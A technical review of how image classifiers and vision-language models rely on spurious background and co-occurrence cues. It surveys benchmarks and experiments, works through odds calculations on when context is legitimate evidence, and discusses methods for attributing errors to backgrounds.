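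A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose a network has to choose between "dog" and "volleyball", starting from even odds, and a large, clear dog multiplies the odds of "dog" by 1,000. If a volleyball court divides them by 50, the odds are still 20 to 1 for the dog. A small, blurred dog might multiply the odds by only 10, and the same court then makes them 5 to 1 against. The court has the same effect on the odds in both pictures, but it changes the network's answer only in the second.

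Fatima and colleagues also built a version with backgrounds that strongly suggest another class. They took backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could often identify with the object removed, such as volleyball and canoe, and pasted in dogs of various breeds and box turtles. When the objects were quarter-size and in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base recognised 79.8% of them on their own backgrounds and 17.0% on the misleading ones. When the smallest objects were in the corner of a misleading background, it recognised 1% of them, and the other four networks recognised none.

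The experiment has no neutral background, so if accuracy falls when a small fish is moved from a river to a street, the results cannot show whether the street was misleading or the river had been useful. The random backgrounds can also contain other objects that belong to ImageNet classes, so some answers counted as wrong may correctly name something in the picture. Because the researchers cut the objects out along boxes, each object kept a little of its old surroundings, including anything attached to it, such as a collar. The dataset therefore tests reliance on backgrounds better than reliance on co-occurring objects.

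### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models learn from far more varied data than ImageNet classifiers, but cues in the surroundings mislead them too. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) extended the search for photographs that show a cue without the object to three such models. Across 380 kinds of object, they found more than 19,000 clusters of similar real photographs, 950,000 in all, in which a model reported an object that was not there. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) attributes such errors to pairs of objects that often appear together in training, and tests this by editing pictures to break up the pairs.

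*Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from a model's errors instead of a list of suspected cues. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. When prompted about these errors, it labeled 1,717 of them as caused by a misleading correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

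The researchers tested each suspected cue by generating ten synthetic pictures with it and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They retained a cue only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, which left the 124 correlations in the benchmark. GPT-4.5 sorted these into six categories, and the researchers checked its work. Co-occurring objects account for 33.1% and backgrounds for at most 28%. The largest category, at 37.1%, consists of pictures in which something prominent distracts the model from the subject of the question. For example, a model may give the wrong answer about a person sitting in a corner because someone else is jumping in the middle, which is arguably a failure of attention with no learned correlation behind it.

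The researchers tested 15 models, all since replaced by newer ones, on the 124 original photographs. The best two, versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, unsurprisingly, since the photographs came from its own errors. The synthetic pictures give a fairer comparison for models that played no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 50.0% of the questions about synthetic pictures that contained the cue, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions from the same sources.

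Further training on the synthetic pictures raised a small Qwen2.5 model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations it had not been trained on, but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that models depend on these shortcuts for some of their performance on ordinary questions. But in every training picture with a cue, the answer suggested by the cue was wrong, so the model may have learned to avoid the obvious answer. That would also raise the first score and lower the second.

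*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measured misses and false reports separately, using 2,000 yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs. Half were about objects that were present but unexpected, and half were about objects that were absent but would have fitted the scene. GPT-5, for instance, missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

| Model | Unexpected objects missed | Expected but absent objects reported |
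|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | about 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector | 8% | 45% |

GPT-5 mostly missed objects, while the detector mostly reported objects that weren't there, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing tests, which often report one overall score without separating answers based on the object from those based on its background.

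Some of the misses have little to do with context, because Li and colleagues chose the unexpected objects from the smaller ones in each picture. They also compared these with objects of similar size in an older test, where the objects suit their scenes. GPT-5 still did worse on the unexpected objects, finding 84% of the large ones and 68% of the small ones, compared with 94% and 78% in the older test. This loss of about ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect of context than the full 29%.

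Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model released in February 2026, on the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet and on COCO's everyday scenes.

| Pictures | Objects recognised, cue present | Objects recognised, cue absent | Absent objects reported, cue present | Absent objects reported, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious ImageNet's classes | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
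| COCO | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

These figures are close to worst cases because they reflect only the most influential cue for each class, and a typical cue would matter less. Hosseini and colleagues chose the cues separately for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank Qwen3.5 against older models. They are also weak evidence about the much larger models that lead the field in late 2026. They do show that a model trained on very broad data can still falsely detect an object ten times as often when a familiar cue is present.

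The language part of these models is probably not the main source of the problem. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a model's image-processing part alone. These recognised objects about 6 percentage points less often without the cue, a drop similar to that of the complete Qwen2-VL, an older relative of Qwen3.5. In another test, they removed the pieces of the picture that contained the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50% of the pictures with strong cues and 37% of those with weak ones, compared with 7% of completely black pictures. The missing pieces may have revealed the object's outline, which would help explain the high rate even for pictures with weak cues.

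### Why test accuracy can stay high

For false negatives, the effect on accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀

A classifier's overall accuracy is pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀, where p is the share of pictures that contain the cue, a₁ is the accuracy on those pictures, and a₀ is the accuracy on the rest. Suppose 95% of the cows in a test set stand on grass, and a classifier recognises 99% of those but only 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 96%. On a farm where only 20% of the pictures show grass, the same classifier would recognise 52% of the cows, because p is lower even though a₁ and a₀ are unchanged.

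An ordinary test can miss false positives entirely. If a camera pointed at a garden feeder took 1,000 pictures and 20 of them showed a hummingbird, a classifier that labels every feeder "hummingbird" would be right about those 20 and wrong about the other 980. Labeling feeders this way would not lower its accuracy on ImageNet, because every feeder there appears with a hummingbird.

A classifier's ordinary accuracy does not show how much it relies on spurious cues. Singla and Feizi illustrate 15 of the classes in which a spurious cue mattered much more than a core one, and the network's ordinary accuracy was above 95% on 11 of them. In the Spurious ImageNet table, VOLO-D5 and the second ConvNeXt-L are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but photographs showing only the cue outscored photographs of the actual object about 12% of the time for VOLO-D5 and 9% for the ConvNeXt-L.

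Higher test accuracy can even accompany worse results on misleading backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with basic training to one trained on heavily altered pictures. The altered pictures raised ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, but accuracy on quarter-size objects in the corner of a random background fell from 46.6% to 36.4%. That drop may overstate the harm, because one of the alterations, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and trains the network to divide its answer between the two by area. The network therefore learns to give a small pasted rectangle only a small share of the answer, and the test images, from Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, are also made by pasting rectangles.

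The same failure has occurred with real medical images. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did badly when it was moved between hospitals because it had learned to identify where an X-ray came from. If pneumonia is more common among one hospital's patients than another's, identifying the hospital helps predict the diagnosis in a test set drawn from both. This doesn't help at a third hospital, where the detector can only use what it learned about lungs.

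## When the background is legitimate evidence

The case for training a classifier to ignore backgrounds has four steps:

1. The object alone determines the label, since a cow is a cow wherever it stands.
2. A classifier therefore needs no evidence from the rest of the picture.
3. The backgrounds that appear with an object change from place to place.
4. A classifier that has to work in new places should therefore ignore backgrounds.

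The argument against relying on the background works well for a cow in full view, because the head is enough to identify the cow and the next farm may have no pasture. It works less well when a photograph shows too little of the object to identify it, or when the classifier will be used in only one kind of place.

### When the object is not enough

A classifier that ignored the scene would have nothing to label in classes such as "lakeside" and "coral reef". Someone who argues that classifiers should ignore the background can exclude these classes and apply the argument only to objects such as cows.

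A bigger problem is that a classifier receives only a photograph of the object. Janouskova and colleagues show a picture of a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. The correct label is still spectacled bear, but the visible fur could belong to another kind of bear, so the surrounding vegetation can help identify it.

Small objects cause the same difficulty, because a few pixels may fit several classes. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, measured this with a search task. Given one object in a photograph, a network had to find another of the same kind among about 845,000 objects in other photographs. Meivar and Avidan then replaced everything around the first object with grey and repeated the search. Ten networks kept between 28% and 67% of their original accuracy. On average, they kept 80% for the largest third of objects and 20% for the smallest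 third.

The grey itself causes some of this loss. When a search failed, the network's description of the object had usually become more like its descriptions of objects on plain backgrounds, and about a third of the changed results were kites. But pasting objects into random real scenes also lowered accuracy for all ten networks, so grey can't be the only cause. Meivar and Avidan note that their test measures how much a network depends on context, not whether that context is spurious.

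Another task required the networks to find the same individual object again, so the typical scene for that kind of object should matter less. The network that kept 67% of its accuracy in the first task kept 98% in this one, but the weakest network kept only 20%.

People use context too. Irving Biederman's *Perceiving Real-World Scenes* (1972) reported that people identified an object in a briefly shown photograph less accurately when the rest of the scene was jumbled, even when they knew where to look. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) cites recent work with a similar result for scrambled scenes. *Context in object detection* gives the example of a keyboard that is hard to recognise alone in a poor-quality image but easy to recognise on a desk in front of a monitor.

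Psychologists disagree about whether context helps people see the object or only helps them guess. In 1998, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson repeated one of Biederman's later experiments with controls for guessing, and objects that suited the scene no longer had an advantage. The disagreement matters less for a classifier, because a good guess based on the scene is still more accurate than one made without it.

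The background could also help distinguish species that look alike but live in different places. Janouskova and colleagues tested this on photographs of fungi. A network given whole photographs had an average accuracy per species of 47.6%, compared with 45.0% for one trained and tested on crops of the fungus. The accuracy of BioCLIP, a model for recognising living things, fell from 18.6% to 13.6% when given only the crops. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that the surroundings show the habitat and other specimens growing nearby. They also say that their program located fungi less precisely than other objects, so poor crops may explain some of the loss.

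### Adding up the evidence

A calculation with odds shows how much a background should count. Suppose a half-hidden bear could be either a spectacled bear, which lives in the Andes, or an American black bear, and that both are equally likely at first. The visible part of the animal is twice as likely to look this way if it is a spectacled bear, which gives odds of 2:1. The vegetation is six times as common in pictures of spectacled bears, which gives 6:1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent for each species, the odds multiply:

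2/1 × 6/1 = 12/1

The probability of "spectacled bear" is then 12/13, or 92%. It can be lower if the fur and the forest are not independent evidence, for example if a dense forest also makes the fur look darker. In the extreme case where the fur adds no information beyond the forest, the odds stay at 6:1, a probability of 86%.

In a zoo, both species may live in similar enclosures. When they do, the vegetation doesn't help distinguish them, so the odds should be 2:1 and the probability 67%. A classifier that still reports 92% picks the same species but is far too confident.

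The classifier can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the half-hidden animal is a black bear in an enclosure planted like an Andean forest. The visible fur favours "black bear" by 2:1, but the classifier counts the vegetation as 6:1 against it. The combined odds are 1:3, so the classifier gives the correct species a probability of only 25%. If the bear were in full view, the animal alone might give odds of 50:1. The same vegetation would reduce these to 50:6, or about 8:1, and the classifier would give the correct species a probability of 89%.

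These figures assume that the classifier gives the habitat the weight it deserves in the wild. A more general formula is

combined odds = (odds from the animal) × (odds from the habitat)ʷ

where w is the weight on the habitat. A classifier with w = 0 ignores the habitat, and one with w = 1 uses it at the strength that is right in the wild. With w = 3, it counts the habitat as if three independent backgrounds all pointed the same way. The table shows the probability that each classifier gives to the correct species.

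| Photograph | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden bear, usual habitat (2:1 and 6:1) | 67% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Half-hidden bear, misleading habitat (2:1 and 1:6) | 67% | 25% | 1% |
| Bear in full view, misleading habitat (50:1 and 1:6) | 98% | 89% | 19% |

Whether the habitat is valid evidence depends on whether the 6:1 ratio still holds where the classifier will be used. When the habitat misleads, the harm depends on how much weight the classifier gives it relative to the evidence from the animal. Only the classifier with w = 3 misclassifies the bear in full view.

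The validity of background evidence is also a matter of degree. Suppose this vegetation appears in 60% of wild photographs of spectacled bears, 10% of wild photographs of black bears, and 30% of zoo photographs of either species. If half the photographs of each species come from zoos, the vegetation appears in 45% of spectacled bear photographs and 20% of black bear photographs, a likelihood ratio of 2.25:1 in favor of spectacled bear. A half-hidden bear with this background should then get odds of 4.5:1, or an 82% probability, of being a spectacled bear.

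Changes in background between places are therefore a reason to give backgrounds less weight, but not always a reason to ignore them. Arjovsky and colleagues' definition would count the vegetation as spurious because its link with the species differs between zoos and the wild. But a developer who knew the mix of photographs would do better to use the vegetation as 2.25:1 evidence than to discard it.

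The best reply is that developers often don't know what mix of places a classifier will face. Ordinary training sets the weight given to the background from the training photographs, and that weight may not suit the next place. A developer who expects unfamiliar conditions may reasonably accept lower accuracy in familiar places to avoid bad errors in new ones.

This reply is weaker when the setting is stable. A camera fixed above a milking platform records the same rails and stalls every day, so a classifier that didn't use them would lose evidence and would benefit only if the farm moved the camera or rebuilt the platform.

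### What happens without the background

The results for ImageNet photographs fit this account. Bersch and colleagues used ImageNet's validation photographs to measure both the loss of 12 to 16 points on plain backgrounds and the 13.3% accuracy from backgrounds alone. In these photographs, objects and backgrounds go together much as they do in the training set, so the background is informative, and even a classifier that gave it exactly the right weight would lose accuracy without it. Some of the loss may also occur because objects look unfamiliar on plain backgrounds.

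In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) estimated how many ImageNet photographs can't be recognised without their backgrounds. They covered either the object or everything outside its bounding box, then tested existing networks on what was left. The table shows the accuracy of two of the networks, measured against corrected labels that allow more than one right answer.

| Network | Whole picture | Object only | Background only |
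|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 81.9% | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 80.7% | 78.6% | 13.8% |

CLIP lost 2 points without the background, while ViT-B/32 lost 10. How much a network relies on the background therefore seems to depend partly on how well it recognises the object.

Taesiri and colleagues also let the networks try many zoomed versions of each picture, and counted the picture as recognised if the network labelled any version correctly. ViT-B/32 recognised 98.75% of whole pictures and 95.50% of those showing only the object. They conclude that only 3.25% of the pictures required the background. With the object covered, the network still recognised 45.23% of them.

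These last figures are hard to apply to ordinary use, because the scoring uses the correct answer to select the best zoom. ViT-B/32 was scored with about 168 zooms, and 168 different random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one about 17% of the time. The 3.25% is probably also too low for a classifier that processes each picture only once.

Removing the background can also raise accuracy. While developing RCOR, a method that combines predictions from the object and its context, Janouskova and colleagues tested two models on several sets of photographs, first with whole pictures and then with crops around the object. The sets included CounterAnimal, in which each kind of animal appears on both common and rare backgrounds, and ImageNet-A, which consists of real photographs that an older network misclassified.

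| Photographs | ConvNeXt, whole picture | ConvNeXt, crop | SigLIP2, whole picture | SigLIP2, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 60.9% | 64.6% |

Cropping helped more, or did less harm, on rare backgrounds than on common ones, as expected if backgrounds are useful only where they are familiar. However, a crop also makes the object larger. When Janouskova and colleagues simply cut off the edges of each picture, ConvNeXt's accuracy on rare backgrounds rose to 76.7%, nearly as high as with crops around the animal. On ImageNet-A, Taesiri and colleagues raised an older network's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging the middle of each picture. The crops therefore don't show how much of the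 improvement came from removing a misleading background.

### Backgrounds that fit more or less well

Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to test how much the choice of background matters. The test varies how well the background fits the object, using cut-out objects from 918 classes and 1,137 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object.

They measured fit by comparing how trained classifiers represent the two classes involved, the class of the pasted object and that of the erased one. If u and v are the lists of final-layer weights for two classes, the distance between the classes is

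1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure, hens are close to other birds and holsters are close to weapons. A pasted hen therefore fits well where another bird used to be, but poorly where a television used to be.

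They then made nearly 954,000 pictures and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell with distance in every model. The drop from the best-fitting to the worst-fitting backgrounds ranged from 9 to 19 points and averaged 14.5. The average drop shrank to 9.9 points after they accounted for the object's size and position and for differences in difficulty between individual backgrounds and cut-outs.

Even the best-fitting backgrounds in this comparison came from other classes, the 25 most similar to the object's own. The fall therefore measures the difference between a fairly plausible setting and an implausible one, not how much an object's usual background helps. The result also depends on measuring distance as classifiers do. The curves looked quite different when Bersch and colleagues used distances based on language or on a dictionary of concepts.

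With some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the fit got worse. This happened more often with rooms, roads and other human settings than with natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they haven't established the cause.

They also examined the errors of one transformer, a network that divides a picture into small patches. In some errors, many patches pointed to the right object. The right class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, and its median rank was second. This is what we would expect if the network had detected the object but given the background too much weight. However, in most of the extra errors on badly fitting backgrounds, few patches pointed to the object.

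The same scene can also help one model and hurt another. Vilas and colleagues asked two models that answer questions about pictures to choose an object's name from eight options. InternVL chose correctly 91% of the time when it saw the whole scene and 76% when it saw only the object on grey. LLaVA, an older model, chose correctly 62% of the time with the scene and 71% without it.

The seven wrong options were objects typical of other scenes, so a model that recognised a kitchen could have chosen the only kitchen object on the list without looking closely at the object itself. This probably made the scene more useful than it would be in practice, which makes LLaVA's lower score with the scene more surprising. The background may not be the only cause of that lower score, because a whole scene also contains other objects that might distract a model.

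### Why removing a spurious cue can lower accuracy

Ignoring a background can lower accuracy even when the object is in full view and fully determines the label. Khani and Liang give one reason from earlier research, which is that removing a spurious cue can damage the core cues, as when an inaccurate mask cuts off a bear's ears.

Another is the effect that Khani and Liang found themselves, in which a spurious feature stands in for a core feature missing from the training examples. A version of their earlier example with three core features shows that the same spurious feature can help with some cases and hurt with others. The correct rule is

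y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. In the only training example, z₁ is 1 and the other two core features are 0, so s is 1 and y is 2. As before, training picks the smallest weights that fit.

Without s, the model learns to predict 2z₁. With s, it learns to predict z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The weight on z₂ happens to be correct, but the weight on z₃ has the wrong sign.

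| New case | Correct answer | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing s makes the model worse on cases where z₂ varies and better on cases where z₃ varies. The general result also depends on the weight. Both s and y have a part that comes from combinations of core features missing from the training examples, which we can call the unseen part. Let w be the weight the model puts on s, A the average product of the two unseen parts in the new cases, and B the average square of the unseen part of s. Using s then changes the model's average squared error by

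w²B − 2wA

When A is positive, a small positive weight on s lowers the error, and the best weight is A/B. Above twice that weight, the model would do better without s. So a spurious feature can help at one weight and do harm at a higher one, much like the bear's habitat. When A is negative, any positive weight makes the model worse.

This proof covers only simple linear models without noise, so Khani and Liang also ran experiments with neural networks. In one, they trained a network on 1,000 labelled examples to decide whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. They did this with and without an extra label for whether the person was wearing earrings.

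| People in the photographs | Share of the test set | Accuracy with the earring label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one point because it hurt the two matching groups, people with both and people with neither, who make up two thirds of the test set. It helped the people for whom earrings were misleading. If all four groups were the same size, their accuracies would average 73.3% with the label and 77.6% without it. Whether removing the cue improves the network's accuracy therefore depends on how common each group is where the network is used.

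The experiment is only indirect evidence about backgrounds, because earrings are co-occurring objects and Khani and Liang withheld a label without erasing the earrings from the photographs. The cue may also have helped simply because lipstick is hard to see in some pictures. In another experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between using and removing the spurious label shrank as the researchers added training examples. That fits their explanation and suggests the effect matters most when labelled photographs are scarce.

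Removing one spurious cue can also make a model depend more on another. In a linear example with two spurious features, each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1. Khani and Liang found a similar effect with the photographs: when they removed hair colour as an additional cue but kept the earring label, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. A developer who trains a classifier to ignore pastures should therefore check whether it has started to rely more on brown coats.

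## Finding which kind of cue caused an error

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a brown horse in a pasture as "cow". The pasture, the horse's coat, or the two together could have caused the error. A developer can test these explanations by changing the photograph and running the classifier again, but each result supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to.

### What the basic tests can show

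| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | The answer depended on the cue in this photograph | Whether the gap itself changed the answer |
| Show the cue alone | The cue is enough to produce the label | Whether the classifier relied on it when the object was visible |
| Swap the background | The answer depends on the background | Whether the new background misled or the old one had helped |
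| Show the object alone | Whether the object is enough to produce the error | Which part or property of the object matters |
| Read a heatmap | Roughly where the influential regions are | What about a region mattered, and what the answer would be without it |

Singla and Feizi's noise is a mild way of removing a cue, and Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs of empty feeders show a cue alone.

Removing one cue at a time can miss both cues when either is enough to cause the error. If the classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects a pasture or a brown coat, then for a picture of a brown horse in a pasture, erasing only the pasture or recolouring only the horse won't change the answer. The classifier answers "horse" only after both changes.

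The gap left by a removed cue can also act as a new cue. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, covered parts of photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The network then labelled a panda as "soccer ball". It labelled a brambling, a small bird, as "crossword puzzle", perhaps because the covered squares looked like a crossword.

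A picture of the background alone may still show the object's outline. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation networks, which label each pixel rather than the whole picture. They painted over birds with a uniform colour, and the networks still marked the birds' areas fairly accurately. They take this as evidence that the background is enough to locate a bird, but a plain bird-shaped patch is also easy to find. Filling the gap with plausible scenery avoids the outline but may add new cues.

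A background-swap test is more informative if it includes a neutral background as well as the usual and unusual ones. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the usual background and 60% on the unusual one. If accuracy is 85% on the neutral background, most of the loss comes from the unusual background misleading the classifier. If it is 62%, most of the loss comes from removing the usual background, which was helping the classifier.

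### What CounterAnimal measured

CounterAnimal, a dataset that shows each animal on common and rare backgrounds, illustrates how easily researchers can mistake a drop in accuracy for proof of a cause. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* to test CLIP, a family of models that classify a picture by choosing the closest match among captions for each class.

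They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. After discarding unclear pictures, they labelled each background by hand, using categories such as water, snow and grass. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

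The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Across all classes, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group, most by 9 to 24 points. Wang and colleagues treat the size of the drop as a measure of how much a model relies on spurious backgrounds. Researchers still interpret it this way. For example, *SwordBench* (2026) describes the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

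However, the two groups differ in more than their backgrounds. The easy vultures are in the sky, probably flying with their wings spread, while the hard ones are in trees, probably perched among branches. A model that ignored backgrounds could still make more errors on the second group.

An average class has about 159 easy photographs and 132 hard ones, and chance alone can easily produce a 5-point difference between groups that small. Chance can't explain an average drop of 30 points, but choosing the groups by a CLIP model's accuracy tends to put photographs that are difficult for any reason into the hard group. Testing other models on the same photographs doesn't correct for this, because a vulture photographed from a bad angle is harder for them to recognize too.

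The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' reading is that models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models did. If the hard photographs were simply harder to classify, both kinds of model should have lost about the same amount. But the hard photographs were chosen using a CLIP model's errors, so we would expect CLIP models to lose more accuracy whatever caused those errors.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out each animal, placed it on grey and enlarged it. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The backgrounds may therefore explain up to 6.5 points, or 43% of the gap, while the animals in the hard group seem to be harder to recognise even without their backgrounds. Even the 6.5 points may be too high, because enlarging the animals can also help. Rubinstein and colleagues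 also report that the gap barely changed for AlphaCLIP, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because AlphaCLIP receives the whole picture, including the background, plus a mask marking where to focus.

### Sorting the errors one by one

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked for the region behind each individual error. Their method has five steps:

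1. CLIP divides a picture into a grid of 196 patches and computes a list of numbers describing each. The method sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar descriptions, so that most of the water might fall into one cluster and most of the bird into another.
2. It blocks attention to one cluster at a time. Attention is the process by which the network gathers information from the patches into a summary of the whole picture. Setting a patch's attention score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero.
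3. It measures how much less similar the summary becomes to the caption for the predicted class. If *s* is the original similarity and *sₖ* the similarity with cluster *k* blocked, the drop is *s* − *sₖ*. Dividing by the sum of the drops for all clusters gives each cluster's share. If blocking the water lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.22, blocking the bird lowers it to 0.28 and the other clusters have no effect, the water's share is 0.08/0.10, or 80%.
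4. A separate program, GroundedSAM, outlines the foreground. The error counts as driven by the foreground or the background depending on how far the heatmap of shares overlaps with each.
5. For errors driven by the foreground, GPT-4o judges whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs (a kind of gibbon) do.

A classifier can use the background to reach a correct answer, and cues from the object itself can lead it to a wrong one. In one CounterAnimal photograph, CLIP relied mainly on the water to correctly recognise a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams. In another, it mistook a jaguar for a cheetah, although the heatmap highlighted the animal.

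The table gives the results for the two CounterAnimal groups. The last row is the product of the first two.

| | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, as a share of all images | 32.1% | 46.6% |
| Driven by the background, as a share of errors | 6.23% | 7.26% |
| Driven by the background, as a share of all images | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that the shares of errors are nearly the same in both groups. As a share of all images, background-driven errors are about 70% more common in the hard group, but they account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 extra errors per 100 images.

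On ImageNet, the background drove 9.1% of errors, and confusions between similar classes made up 46.6%. Both figures are shares of errors, and the match with the hard group's error rate is a coincidence. On CounterAnimal, these confusions made up 60.4% of errors.

In the remaining 44% or so of the ImageNet errors, the foreground led to a class that looks clearly different from the labelled one. Many of these errors may come from co-occurring objects. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, the GroundedSAM prompt includes both the named class and "foreground objects", so distracting items such as a bucket count as foreground. If the confusions between similar classes all come from the labelled object, the surroundings as a whole could cause anywhere from 9% to 53% of the errors.

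### Why new backgrounds cost far more than 9%

The same researchers built COVAR, a dataset in which they control the changes. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

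This is compatible with the finding that backgrounds drive few errors, because the two figures measure different things. The 23.78 points are the effect of changing the background, as a share of all images. The 9.1% is the share of errors in which the heatmap for the wrong class lies mainly on the background. A background can cause an error in two ways without that heatmap lying mainly on it.

The background may tip a close decision. Suppose a horse's appearance gives "horse" 10 points and "cow" 9, and the pasture adds 3 points to "cow". The classifier then answers "cow", 12 points to 10. The error counts as driven by the foreground because three quarters of the support for "cow" comes from the animal, but without the pasture the classifier would have answered "horse".

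The other way is for a helpful background to disappear. Suppose a polar bear's appearance gives "polar bear" 8 points and another animal 10, and snow normally adds 4 points to "polar bear". On grass, the other animal wins 10 to 8. The grass contributes nothing, so the heatmap for the wrong answer highlights the bear, and no heatmap can highlight the missing snow.

Both effects would also help explain why Rubinstein and colleagues attribute up to 43% of the CounterAnimal gap to backgrounds, while the estimate from the heatmaps is about 10%.

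Background-driven errors became more common in COVAR, rising to 15.6% of errors for the CLIP model used in the main analysis. That model correctly classified 52.2% of the pictures with new backgrounds, so it made background-driven errors on about 7.5% of them. If 9.1% of its errors on the original photographs were background-driven, as on ImageNet, it made such errors on about 2.2% of those photographs. The difference of about 5 points is just over a fifth of the 23.78-point drop in accuracy. Some of the rest of the drop may come from the editing, although 41 people who checked the edited pictures gave them an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object.

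Agarwal and colleagues then made other changes to the pictures with new backgrounds. The table shows two of these changes for the same CLIP model.

| Pictures | Accuracy | Driven by the background, share of errors | Driven by the background, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| New background and smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

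Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object lowered accuracy almost equally, but the share of errors driven by the background doubled only when the object shrank. The method may account for part of the doubling, because when the object is tiny, even a randomly spread heatmap will mostly overlap the background.

### When the location is wrong

The layers of a network mix information between patches of an image, so the numbers for a bird's wing can also carry information about its head. Heatmaps made from later layers can therefore be misleading, because they are based on the assumption that the numbers for a patch describe only that patch.

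Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this mixing within objects. They divided birds and faces into parts and trained simple classifiers to predict attributes, such as the colour of a bird's head, from the numbers for one part at a time. Part specificity for a part *g* is

PS(*g*) = (average score using the correct part) − (average score using the other parts)

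The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when images with an attribute rank above those without it. If the head's numbers predict head attributes with a score of 0.50 and the other parts' numbers score 0.48 on the same attributes, the head's part specificity is 0.02. The final figure is the average over all parts.

A low value may mean that the network mixed the parts, or that the parts are really correlated, as when birds with blue heads also have blue wings. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared late masking, which selects a part after the network has processed the whole picture, with early masking, which blocks attention between parts in every layer. Early masking prevents mixing but leaves real correlations in place.

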